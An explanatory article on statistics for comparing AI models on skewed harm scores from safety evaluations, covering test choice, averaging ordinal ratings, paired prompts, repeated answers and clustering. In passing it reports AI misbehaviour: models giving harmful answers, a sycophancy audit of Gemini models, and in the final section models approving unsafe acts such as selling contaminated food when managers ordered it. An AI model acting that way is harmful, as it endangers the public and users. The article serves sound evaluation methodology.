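# Choosing a Statistical Test to Compare AI Models on Skewed Harm Scores

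## What harm scores are and why most of them are near zero

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model responds to dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a method of self-harm. Evaluators send the model a fixed list of prompts. A grader then gives each answer a harm score, a number for how harmful it is, with 0 meaning harmless. The grader may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model.

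People mostly use harm scores to compare a new model with the one it will replace, or one company's product with another's. But any list of prompts is only a sample of what users could ask, so a gap between two models on one list may be luck. The usual tools for telling luck from a real difference are the t-test and its confidence interval. Both are based on the bell-shaped normal curve, which harm scores don't resemble, because most of a capable model's answers score zero and a few score very high. Analysts can instead use tests based only on the order of the scores or the direction of the differences between them, such as the Mann–Whitney and sign tests. But these tests don't measure average harm, and they can rank the two models in the opposite order on the same data.

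### How an answer becomes a number

The simplest score is a yes/no flag. HarmBench is a benchmark (a fixed, public set of test prompts) containing requests about topics such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical or biological harm. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, from a Stanford lab that releases results answer by answer, covers 81 models on 400 of these requests. A classifier marks each reply safe or unsafe. Other flags record refusals, which are not always the right answer. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* data come from 450 prompts, some of which are harmless questions that sound dangerous, while others are similar-looking prompts that are unsafe.

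Some scales have more than two levels. XSTest originally sorted replies into four, which the Stanford data reduce to two. On a 1–5 scale, 1 might stand for a clean refusal and 5 for complete, usable instructions; subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts the rating to a harm score between 0 and 1. Some graders give a fraction directly. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* data, which cover 100 blunt requests about severe harms, keep the grader's intermediate ratings, but 1 is the best score and 0 the worst, so an analyst has to subtract each rating from 1 to get a harm score.

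Scores also depend on what the grader counts as harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report released with the models, describes deliberately conservative grading. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained how to inject more safely. The grader flagged answers like this for their procedural detail, even though many of them discouraged drug use. A yes/no flag gives such an answer a 1, the same score as a complete set of harmful instructions, while a rubric that allows fractions might give it 0.1. Graders misjudge some answers on any scale, but these two scores would differ even if the grader made no mistakes.

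### Two invented models

Suppose two models answer the same 500 prompts, and a grader scores every answer from 0 to 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scoring 0 | 450 | 490 |
| Answers scoring above 0 | 50, each 0.1 | 10, each 1.0 |
| Mean harm score | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Model A fails on fifty prompts and Model B fails on ten different ones, so both score 0 on the remaining 440. Is Model A, which gives a slightly harmful answer to one prompt in ten, safer than Model B, which gives the worst possible answer to one in fifty?

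The *mean* is the average. Model A's fifty scores of 0.1 add up to 5, so its mean over 500 scores is 0.01. The *median* is the middle score after sorting. It is 0 for both models and would stay at 0 until about half of a model's answers were harmful, so it is nearly useless here.

The *standard deviation* measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each score and the mean. Model A's standard deviation is 0.03 and Model B's is 0.14, which is seven times Model B's mean.

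*Skewness* measures how lopsided the scores are. It is the average of the scores' cubed distances from the mean, with each distance measured in standard deviations. Cubing keeps the sign and magnifies large distances. Each of Model B's harmful answers lies 0.98 above the mean, or 7 standard deviations, and 7 cubed is 343. These answers make up 2% of the total, so they contribute about 6.9 to the average, while the 490 zeros contribute almost nothing. Model B's skewness is therefore about 6.9, compared with 2.7 for Model A and 0 for a normal curve.

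### Why real scores look like this

When answers are scored yes/no, with 1 for harmful and 0 for not harmful, the share of harmful answers, *p*, determines the whole distribution of scores, so a published rate is enough to reconstruct it. The skewness is (1 − 2*p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, for instance, includes a test with 300 election-related requests that break the company's rules. Claude Fable 5 gave harmless answers 99.33% of the time through the API, the interface that software developers use. That corresponds to 298 zeros and two ones. The other four models in the table scored 100%, so their data are all zeros.

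In HarmBench, too, one of the 81 models received the same mark on all 400 requests. Stanford AIMS also fitted a Rasch model to the answers, a formula in which the chance of a safe reply depends only on the model's overall safety minus the prompt's difficulty. The lab held back a fifth of the replies to check the fit. Given one safe and one unsafe reply from that fifth, the formula gave the safe one a higher chance of being safe about 92% of the time. Unsafe replies are concentrated among the less safe models and the harder prompts, which leaves the safer models with many zeros.

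Several things push the scores down to zero. Developers train models to refuse, and a blunt request is easy to recognise. The scale also has a floor, so a curt refusal and a thoughtful, caring one both score 0. A fixed list of prompts also gets easier as models improve. Stanford AIMS marks HarmBench, XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests as saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company moved to a harder set because its earlier standard evaluations had become "relatively saturated". OpenAI built the replacement around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates there do not represent ordinary use.

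How many scores fall near zero depends on the prompts as well as the model. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested commercial models with 250 adversarial prompts and a pass/fail grader. The safest model passed 86.2% of the time and the least safe 52.4%. On prompts about privacy and impersonation, the average pass rate was 24.3%, so most of the scores were at the harmful end. The table below shows the skewness formula applied to these results and to Anthropic's API results.

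| Test | Share of failing answers | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, single requests about suicide and self-harm | 0.33% | 17.3 |
| Claude Fable 5, election-related requests | 0.67% | 12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, harmful requests in 16 policy areas | 5.33% | 4.0 |
| Safest of 20 commercial models, 250 prompts | 13.8% | 2.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5, multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm | 46% | 0.2 |
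| All 20 commercial models, privacy and impersonation prompts | 75.7% | −1.2 |

Claude Mythos 5 was tested on the same subject in two formats, and its scores had a skewness of 17.3 in one and almost none in the other. The multi-turn test has its own rubric, so the two failure rates are not comparable as measures of safety, but the score distributions do differ in shape. Contreras compared the 20 models by analysis of variance, which extends the t-test to more than two groups. This method suits scores like these much better than it would suit those from the election test.

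Safer systems also produce more skewed data. On Anthropic's consumer site, where every conversation includes standing safety instructions, Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate on the 16 policy areas drops from 5.33% to 0.47%, and the skewness rises from 4.0 to 14.5.

### From 500 prompts to a claim about a model

If the evaluators drew 500 new prompts of the same kind, each model's mean would be slightly different. The *standard error* estimates how much the mean would vary between such draws. For independent prompts, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, which gives 0.0013 for Model A and 0.0063 for Model B.

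If you repeatedly averaged a large number of independent scores, the averages would approximately follow a normal curve, even if the individual scores did not. This is the *central limit theorem*. It requires the scores to have a finite spread, which any scale from 0 to 1 guarantees. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. These normal-theory intervals run from 0.0074 to 0.0126 for Model A and from 0.0077 to 0.0323 for Model B. The theorem describes what happens as the number of prompts grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee that 500 is enough, and lopsided scores need more prompts than symmetric ones.

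This kind of interval is called a *confidence interval*. The 95% means that if we repeated the evaluation many times, 95% of the intervals the method produced should contain the true value. The percentage that actually do is the method's coverage, which can be below 95% when scores are skewed.

Before running a statistical test, an analyst picks a target quantity, the feature of the two models that the comparison should estimate, such as the difference in average harm. The test then gives a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models did not differ in that quantity. By convention, analysts report a difference when the p-value is below 0.05.

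A test can make two kinds of error. It can report a difference when the target quantity does not differ, and how often it does this is its *false-positive rate*, which should be 5% with the usual threshold. It can also miss a difference that exists, and its *power* is how often it detects one. Power falls quickly when harms are rare. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 500 on average, a run of 500 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answers, and no test can detect a difference that does not appear in the data.

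Some tests replace the scores with their *ranks*, which are their positions after sorting. Tied scores share the average of the positions they occupy. Among Model B's answers, the 490 zeros each get rank 245.5 and the ten harmful answers each get 495.5. If the grader had given those ten answers 0.2 instead of 1.0, their ranks within Model B's results would stay the same, but the mean would drop from 0.02 to 0.004, below Model A's.

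### How developers report harm rates now

Anthropic's late-2026 cards give most harmless-answer rates with a margin. On harmful requests through the API, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (± 0.73%) and Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% (± 0.16%). The tables do not define the ±, which makes the margins easy to misread. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo, who studies AI evaluation at the Université de Montréal, explains that readers tend to treat a bar of one standard error either side as almost certain to contain the true value, when the chance is only about 68%. Arawjo finds that AI companies' error bars, where they appear at all, are almost always standard errors and often lack a clear label.

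Some of Anthropic's margins look better than that. The Claude Opus 5 card includes an election test of 120 multi-turn conversations, on which Claude Mythos 5 scored 93% (± 5%) and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% (± 6%). If the conversations were independent, the standard errors would be 2.3 and 3.0 percentage points, and multiplying them by 1.96 gives 4.6 and 5.8, which round to the printed margins. In that table, at least, the ± is very probably a 95% interval, although this calculation ignores that the conversations come in groups of ten from the same scenario.

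When a rate is close to 0% or 100%, a symmetric margin of error can extend into impossible values. Claude Fable 5.1's harmless rate on child-safety requests is 99.90% (± 0.15%), so its interval extends past 100%. Claude Opus 5's rate of needless refusals on questions about eating and diet is 0.01% (± 0.02%), which extends below zero. The child-safety tables print no margin where a model scores exactly 100%. The textbook formula would give a margin of zero there, which is also wrong, because a model that answers 1% of such prompts harmfully would still answer 300 of them without a failure about 5% of the time.

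The Claude Opus 5 card gives no intervals for the 300 election requests, or for a test in which Anthropic gave each model 61 malicious coding requests ten times each. Claude Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the coding requests and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89.42%. Anthropic highlights the best scores in that table and notes that the highlighting ignores the margin of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model's election results as slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's, but within the margin of error.

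OpenAI is more explicit in places. It labels the brackets in one GPT-6 Astra table, on resistance to a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing), as 95% confidence intervals. It also describes a decline on hateful image prompts as not statistically significant. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers an older model, reports automated safety results as percentage increases or decreases in performance. From these changes alone, readers cannot work out how many answers were harmful, so they cannot calculate a confidence interval themselves.

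Academic practice is no stricter. Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* stresses, in a survey of methods for the machine-learning conference ICLR, that the tools are available. However, researchers have adopted them unevenly. Better labels would help with part of this, but Arawjo warns that multiplying a standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval works poorly for small samples and for data that are not normally distributed.

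Even a valid confidence interval for the rate of harmless answers describes only how often a model fails, not how harmful those failures are. A strict yes/no grader would give Model A 90% and Model B 98%, even though Model B's average harm is twice as high.

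## Deciding whether to compare average harm, its frequency or its order

Of the two invented models, Model B does more harm on average but Model A fails more often, so which is safer depends on the quantity being compared. That quantity has to be chosen before the test, because each test compares only one. A t-test on the raw scores compares averages. McNemar's test, for yes/no scores on shared prompts, compares how often the models fail. The Mann–Whitney and sign tests compare which model tends to score higher.

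Analysts often choose a test before deciding what to compare. They plot the scores, see the skew, remember that the t-test assumes a normal curve and switch to a rank test. Switching changes the question, and on the 500 invented prompts it also changes the answer. An analyst who runs several tests before settling on a target can also report whichever result is most convenient. Moffat (2022) describes choosing a measure because it suits a test as "the tail wagging the dog" in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, a paper on scoring search engines.

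### Four target quantities

In the formulas below, *a* and *b* are the scores of Model A and Model B, and P is the share of cases in which something happens.

The *difference in means* is mean(*b*) − mean(*a*). A mean combines how often a model fails with how badly it fails. Model A's mean is 10% × 0.1 = 0.01 and Model B's is 2% × 1.0 = 0.02, so the difference is 0.01.

The *difference in the share above a threshold* *c* is P(*b* > *c*) − P(*a* > *c*). If *c* is 0, any harm counts, and the difference is 2% − 10% = −8 percentage points. If *c* is 0.5, only Model B's failures count, and the difference is +2 points. A model's mean score is the average of its shares over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so the mean gives every level of severity equal weight, while a threshold comparison uses only one level. Model A's share is 10% for thresholds below 0.1 and zero from there on, which averages to 0.01.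 Model B's share is 2% at every threshold below 1, which averages to 0.02.

The *chance that one model scores higher than the other* is P(*b* > *a*) + ½P(*b* = *a*). The second term splits ties equally, so 50% means neither model tends to score higher. If the models answer separate prompts, Model B scores higher whenever its answer is harmful, which is 2% of the time. Both models score 0 in 98% × 90% = 88.2% of pairings, so the total is 2% + 44.1% = 46.1%. On the 500 shared prompts, Model B scores higher on 10 and ties on 440, which gives 46%. Ties keep both figures close to 50%, even though Model A has the higher score on 50 of the 60 shared prompts where the scores differ.

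The *tail average* is the mean of a model's *k* highest scores, (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₖ) / *k*, where *x*₁ is the highest score, *x*₂ the next highest and so on. The target is the difference between the two models' tail averages. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), a method for profiling social harms, defines the tail average as the expected score among prompts at or above the 95th percentile. The two definitions agree when ties are few. But Model B's 95th percentile is 0, and every score is at or above 0, so the percentile version would average Model B's scores on all 500 prompts.

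| Quantity | Model A | Model B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm score | 0.01 | 0.02 | Model B |
| Share above 0 | 10% | 2% | Model A |
| Share above 0.5 | 0% | 2% | Model B |
| Chance of the higher score, shared prompts | 54% | 46% | Model A |
| Median | 0 | 0 | Neither |

### What hospital costs have in common with harm scores

Medical statisticians faced the same choice when comparing treatment costs. Most patients cost little, a few with complications cost a great deal, and people who use no services cost nothing. Thompson and Barber (2000) argue in *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?* that researchers should still compare the average. A hospital setting a budget needs the total cost, and only the arithmetic mean gives that total when multiplied by the number of patients.

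One of their examples is a trial of two operations for heavy menstrual bleeding. Removing the lining of the womb cost £320 less on average than a hysterectomy. The difference was £530 between the medians and £417 between the geometric means (averages taken on a logarithmic scale and converted back). A hospital that multiplied the difference in medians by 1,000 patients would expect to save £530,000, although the best estimate is £320,000.

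Another trial compared an exercise programme for back pain with usual care from a family doctor. Mean costs were £360 for the exercise programme and £508 for usual care. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.32, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from £442 less to £146 more for the exercise programme. A Mann–Whitney test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.02. Both calculations are correct, but the second is evidence that the costs follow different distributions, and a hospital can't use it to judge whether its total bill will fall. Thompson and Barber add that people often read the Mann–Whitney test as a comparison of medians, although it responds to differences in the shape of the distributions as well as their location. For example, the two invented models have the same median, but Model A tends to score higher.

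Only some researchers have followed this advice. *Cost-Utility Analysis of the EVOLVO Study on Remote Monitoring*, which reports a trial in heart-failure patients, uses a t-test for costs because policy decisions depend on the mean, though it uses the Mann–Whitney test for other skewed measurements. *Impact of smoking on the treatment cycle and health economics*, a hospital study of lung disease, uses the Mann–Whitney test for costs because they are skewed.

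Later work on costs has mostly kept the mean as the target and debated how to estimate it. *Assessing and comparing costs* (O'Hagan and Stevens, 2003) argues that normal-theory methods and the bootstrap can use skewed data inefficiently even when they are technically valid. *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* (Mihaylova, Briggs and colleagues, 2010), which covers 97 papers, describes the mean as the widely accepted quantity of interest and recommends simple methods for large samples. It also warns against the common practice of reducing skew by adding a small constant to every zero and taking logarithms, because the constant is arbitrary and the method has performed poorly. The problem would be worse with harm scores, since the choice of constant would affect nearly every answer.

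The budget argument also applies to a model that will answer a million requests like those in the test. Model A would do 10,000 units of harm and Model B 20,000, where one unit is the harm done by an answer scoring 1. A company that wants to minimise total harm should therefore prefer Model A, however skewed the scores are. But this assumes that harm scores can be added like sums of money, and ten answers scoring 0.1 may do less harm than one answer scoring 1.0.

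### Whether harm scores can be averaged

Harm graders use such different scales that *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares them only by whether each one ranks harmful replies above harmless ones. Even within a single 1–5 scale, equal differences in rating may not reflect equal differences in harm. The step from 1 to 2 might mean adding a vague hint to a refusal, while the step from 4 to 5 might mean supplying the last missing part of a working recipe.

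An *ordinal* scale shows which answer is worse but not by how much, so you can replace its numbers with any others in the same order. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. You can therefore only multiply the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. That kind of conversion never changes which of two means is larger, but replacing the numbers on an ordinal scale can.

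Suppose the grader had used a 1–5 scale and rated each of Model A's fifty harmful answers 2 and each of Model B's ten harmful answers 5. A rating of 2 converts to a harm score of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, rather than 0.1. Model A's mean becomes 0.025 while Model B's stays at 0.02, so Model A is now worse on average, even though the answers and their order from least to most harmful are the same.

| Harm score for a rating of 2 | Mean, Model A | Mean, Model B | Worse on average | Chance that Model B scores higher |
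|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.02 | Model B | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Model B | 46% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Neither | 46% |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.02 | Model A | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Model A | 46% |

The means cross at 0.2 because Model A fails five times as often as Model B. Model B is worse on average only if each of its failures does more than five times as much harm as each of Model A's. The ranks are the same in every row.

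Rescaling can also reverse a comparison in published results. Abhishek and colleagues tested eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and reported tail averages on two scales. The first is a harm score *H* between 0 and 1, and the second is essentially −log(1 − *H*), which keeps the prompts in the same order. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a worse tail average than Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on the first scale (0.971 against 0.967) and a better one on the second (3.868 against 3.895). The gaps are small and may be noise, but both pairs of figures come from the same answers, so the rescaling accounts for the switch. Abhishek and colleagues average the scores even though they call them only "ordinally meaningful".

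Researchers who evaluate search engines have long disagreed about this problem. One of their standard measures, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first useful result, or 0 if there isn't one. Dropping from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5, the same as dropping from second place to no useful result. In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) say that such measures are only ordinal and that averaging them is unsafe. They rely on a criterion from measurement theory called *meaningfulness*. A statement is meaningful if no rescaling that the scale permits changes whether it is true.

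Ferrante and colleagues give the example of two wineries with five bottles each, scored by sweetness category. The first winery has the higher mean, 14.6 against 14.2. Squaring every score keeps the wines in the same order but reverses the order of the means, with 305.8 for the first winery and 534.2 for the second. The first winery has the higher median before and after squaring. By their criterion, "Model B does more harm on average" is not a meaningful statement about ordinal ratings, but "Model A tends to score higher" is. They accept the sign and Mann–Whitney tests for ordinal data but not the t-test. They also rule out the Wilcoxon signed-rank test because it ranks the sizes of the differences, so replacing a t-test with it doesn't solve the problem.

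To make the steps equal, they replace each score with its position in a list of all the possible scores. Reanalysing standard search-engine comparisons this way changed an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

Moffat disagrees, using the example of a university that pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the pay steps are uneven, yet ten professors who together cost $8,250 a week earn an average of $825. Moffat argues that you can average numbers if something in the real world justifies them, as the payroll does here. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, reply that an interval scale needs equally spaced steps, whatever the reason for the numbers, so the salaries don't form one either. Moffat (2023), in *Categorical,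 Ratio, and Professorial Data*, answers that no average of ordinal data could stay valid under every change to the numbers assigned to the categories, and that it shouldn't have to, because different numbers measure something different. By then, a search-engine conference had told referees in its reviewing guidelines that arithmetic averages require an interval scale.

Moffat has the better argument on salaries. The payroll is a real total, and a theory that forbids dividing it by ten is too strict. But Moffat concedes that a mean is not very informative if the observer is completely free to choose the numbers, and harm scores seldom avoid this problem because a 1–5 rubric usually gives the analyst that freedom. Equal spacing doesn't help, because ratings from 1 to 5 are already equally spaced. To justify an average, the analyst needs an outside reason for the severity weights, such as estimated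 injuries or expert judgements of how many mild answers are as bad as one severe answer, and should fix those weights before seeing the results. Without such a reason, the analyst can still report the break-even point, which here is five mild answers to one severe one, and let readers decide whether they consider one severe answer worse than five mild ones.

Researchers who use language models as graders also differ in how they treat the scores. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly treats its rubric scores as ordinal. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) warn that averaging ordinal scores can reverse an estimated effect, and that collecting more data doesn't fix this. They propose a model that estimates the gaps between rating levels instead of assuming they are equal. But those gaps describe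 how graders use the scale, not how much damage the answers would do, so they can't serve as severity weights.

The share of answers above a threshold avoids the spacing problem, because rescaling the scores and the threshold together can't change the share if the order is preserved. But the share depends heavily on where the grader places answers relative to the threshold. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 set-ups of language-model graders with workers' ratings of AI answers to workplace tasks. In 25 set-ups, the grader agreed with the workers at least 60% of the time on which of two answers was better, counting ties as half. Across all 33, the estimated share of acceptable answers ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. One grader's average was only 0.12 points too high on a nine-point scale, but its scores bunched near the threshold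 and it overstated the acceptable share by 17.3 percentage points.

### What an order-only comparison leaves out

Rank tests give the same result after rescaling because they use only the order of the scores, not how severe each answer is. On the shared prompts, an order-only comparison counts each prompt equally, so Model A is worse by 50 prompts to 10. The count would be the same if Model A's 50 answers scored 0.001 each, even though Model B would then do 200 times as much harm on average.

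The average also loses information about severity if the scale stops at 1. If a mild answer scores 0.1, the worst possible answer counts only as much as ten mild ones. Someone who believes usable instructions for a chemical weapon are worse than a thousand tips on injecting drugs more safely would have to score each tip below 0.001 or extend the scale above 1.

Suppose the evaluators extend the scale and give one of Model B's ten harmful answers a score of 1,000. That one answer raises Model B's mean from 0.02 to 2.018, about 200 times Model A's. Model B's chance of scoring higher than Model A on a shared prompt stays at 46%, and its share of answers above 0.5 stays at 2%. Anyone comparing the models only on those two quantities would miss the catastrophic answer.

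Tail averages keep that information, and they can disagree with both the mean and the ranks. Abhishek and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on the logarithmic scale (0.449 against 0.463), but a higher average over its worst 5% of prompts (3.782 against 3.499). They argue that rare, severe failures often account for most of the practical risk in high-stakes uses, so they propose setting a limit on the tail average and excluding any model that exceeds it, however low its mean.

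## Matched prompts, repeated answers and grader errors

T-tests and rank tests both assume that each row of data is independent and that the grader's scores are correct, whether or not the scores are skewed. If a model answered one prompt ten times, or the grader mistook careful refusals for harmful answers, switching from one test to the other won't help. Before choosing a test, the analyst has to deal with these problems and decide whether to match the two models' answers prompt by prompt.

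### When matching prompts helps

If both models answer the same prompts, the analyst can use a *paired comparison*, which means subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and analyzing the differences. The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so pairing changes the standard error of the estimate but not the estimate itself.

The *variance* is the standard deviation squared. For the difference between two scores *a* and *b*, it is

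Var(*b* − *a*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*),

where the *covariance* Cov(*a*, *b*) is mean(*a* × *b*) − mean(*a*) × mean(*b*). The formula comes from squaring (*b* − mean(*b*)) − (*a* − mean(*a*)) and averaging over prompts. The two squared terms give the variances and the cross term gives −2 Cov(*a*, *b*). Dividing by the number of prompts and taking the square root gives the standard error. If the models answer separate prompts, the covariance term disappears. Pairing therefore helps when the models tend to score high on the same prompts.

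In the 500-prompt data set, the two models never fail on the same prompt, so *a* × *b* is always 0 and the covariance is 0 − 0.01 × 0.02 = −0.0002. The variances are 0.0009 for Model A and 0.0196 for Model B, so the variance of the difference is 0.0209, against 0.0205 for separate prompts. The standard error is 0.0065 instead of 0.0064, so pairing makes the comparison very slightly less precise. Even if all ten of Model B's failures fell on prompts where Model A also failed, the standard error would only drop to 0.0058, because most of the variance comes from Model B's scores of 1.0.

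Pairing is much more useful for two versions of the same model. Suppose a new version of Model B also gives ten answers scoring 1.0, eight of them on prompts where the old version also scored 1.0. The scores differ on only four prompts, so the variance of the difference is 4/500 = 0.008. With separate prompts, the variance would be 0.0392, and the evaluators would need about five times as many prompts to reach the same precision.

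Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide written at Anthropic to the statistics of language-model tests, calls pairing a "free" gain because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. If two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing removes a third of the variance. This gain is not guaranteed for harm scores, since two models with few failures may share none of them. But harm scores can't be negative, so the covariance can't fall below minus the product of the two means. When both means are small, pairing can add only a little variance, so there is little reason not to do it.

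Miller shows that the paired standard error is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B), where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores. Readers often can't calculate this standard error from published results, because a system card that gives only a margin of error for each model leaves out *r*.

Matching also prevents differences between prompts from being mistaken for differences between models. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) uses an internal collection of conversations in which the models received different prompts, and warns that these data can't support a direct comparison of models. For that comparison, it collects responses from six models to the same 600 prompts and matches the results by prompt.

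### Repeated answers to one prompt

Suppose someone duplicates the rows of the 500-prompt data set so that each appears ten times. The data set now has 5,000 rows, but the models have answered no new prompts. The gap in average harm grows from 1.5 standard errors to 4.9. Model A now scores higher on 500 rows and lower on 100, up from 50 and 10. A t-test and a sign test would both indicate much stronger evidence than the data contain.

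Evaluators create a milder version of this problem when they collect several answers to each prompt. Repeated answers are useful because language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, found that a single answer matched the verdict from many answers 92.5% of the time. Agreement fell to 90.3% at temperature 1.0, a high-randomness setting. The study recommends at least three answers per prompt.

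What the extra answers add depends on where the randomness lies. Let *x* be a prompt's average score over all the answers the model might give to it, and let σ² be the variance of those answers around *x*. With *n* prompts and *K* answers to each, Miller gives the variance of the overall mean as

(Var(*x*) + mean(σ²) / *K*) / *n*.

Extra answers shrink only the second term. The table applies this formula to Model B, whose failure rate is 2%, under three explanations of its failures.

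| Where Model B's failures come from | Standard error, 1 answer per prompt | Standard error, 10 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ten prompts always produce a harmful answer | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| Twenty prompts produce one half the time | 0.0063 | 0.0046 |
| Every prompt produces one 2% of the time | 0.0063 | 0.0020 |

An analyst who treats the 5,000 answers as independent will report a standard error of 0.0020 in all three cases, which is right only in the last. Averaging the ten scores for each prompt and computing the standard error from the 500 averages corrects this, and the analyst doesn't need to know which explanation is true.

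Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the temperature to 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, unless temperature 0 is the setting under study. Doing so can change the average score and turn random variation within prompts into variation between prompts, which repeated answers can't reduce. It could also hide rare harms, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in fifty may produce a refusal every time at temperature 0.

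*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with users, treats 8,830 answers as independent in its main tests, although they come from only 350 prompts. The *intra-class correlation*, the share of the variance that lies between prompts, is 0.171. With *m* answers per prompt, clustering multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.171, which is roughly 5.15 for the audit's 25 or so answers per prompt. The 8,830 answers therefore carry as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

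The audit itself reports all this, and its main finding had the same direction in a second test on the 350 prompts. The factor of 2.3 applies to averages over pooled answers. When models are compared on the same prompts, part of the variation between prompts cancels out, as in the paired formula.

### Variants of one template

Different prompts can also be near-copies of each other, so a data set may contain far fewer independent prompts than its stated total. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) introduces a Bengali safety benchmark of 570 synthetic prompts, made by writing 114 harmful requests in five styles each. Anthropic's election test has the same structure, with 120 conversations in groups of ten. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common jailbreak data sets hold only 100 to 500 prompts, and that two widely used safety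 sets consist mainly of prompts with a highly repetitive structure.

A group of related prompts is a *cluster*. Miller borrows a method from the social sciences that allows scores within a cluster to be correlated. Apart from a negligible correction for sample size, the clustered standard error of a mean is

(1/*n*) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (*s*_ic − *s̄*) )² ),

where *s*_ic is the score on prompt *i* in cluster *c* and *s̄* is the overall mean. In other words, subtract the mean from every score, add up the results within each cluster, square each cluster's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of prompts. For a paired comparison, replace each score with the difference between the two models' scores.

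Suppose the 500 invented prompts were 100 requests written five ways. If Model B fails on all five versions of two requests, those two clusters each total 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 and the other 98 each total −0.1. The squared totals add up to 49, so the standard error is 7/500 = 0.014, more than twice the 0.0063 that assumes independent prompts. If the ten failures instead fall on ten different requests, the squared totals add up to 9 and the standard error is 0.006. The formula accounts for how much the failures cluster, so the analyst doesn't have to guess this in advance.

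Using real answers from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on one reading-comprehension test, by 3.05 on another, and by 1.88 on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages.

### When ten prompts produce 2,400 answers

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained models on different sets of written principles and tested them in ten invented workplaces. In each one, managers order the model to approve something the company's own expert has called unlawful or unsafe, such as selling contaminated food. Each model gave 2,460 answers in total to the ten prompts, but Del Pinal and colleagues write that "ten prompts are not 2,460 independent observations". For the overall comparison, they therefore calculated each model's rate of harmful approvals in each workplace, subtracted one model's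 rate from the other's, and ran a paired t-test on the ten differences.

The choice of test matters most in their second experiment, which started from a different base model and collected 2,400 answers per version. A version trained to be subordinate to people approved the harmful act in 82.9% of answers, compared with 78.2% for one trained only to be helpful. If the answers were independent, this gap of 4.7 percentage points would have a p-value of about 0.00004, but the paired t-test gives 0.301. The subordinate version did worse in five workplaces and better in the other five, with gaps ranging from 29.2 points in one direction to 16.7 in the other.

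The intervals below follow from the published rates for each workplace.

| Analysis | Standard error, points | 95% interval, points |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 1.1 | 2.5 to 6.9 |
| Clustered formula, estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 4.0 | −3.2 to 12.6 |
| T-test on ten differences | 4.3 | −4.9 to 14.3 |

The clustered formula gives a narrower interval than the t-test because it assumes many clusters. With only ten, the t-test uses a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96, and its standard error also allows for the small number of differences.

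The interval for independent answers is appropriate for describing how the models behave on these ten prompts, and 240 answers to each prompt make that estimate quite precise. Most readers will take the result as a claim about workplaces like these in general, which needs the wider interval. Even the wider interval treats the ten workplaces as if they were a random sample of all such workplaces.

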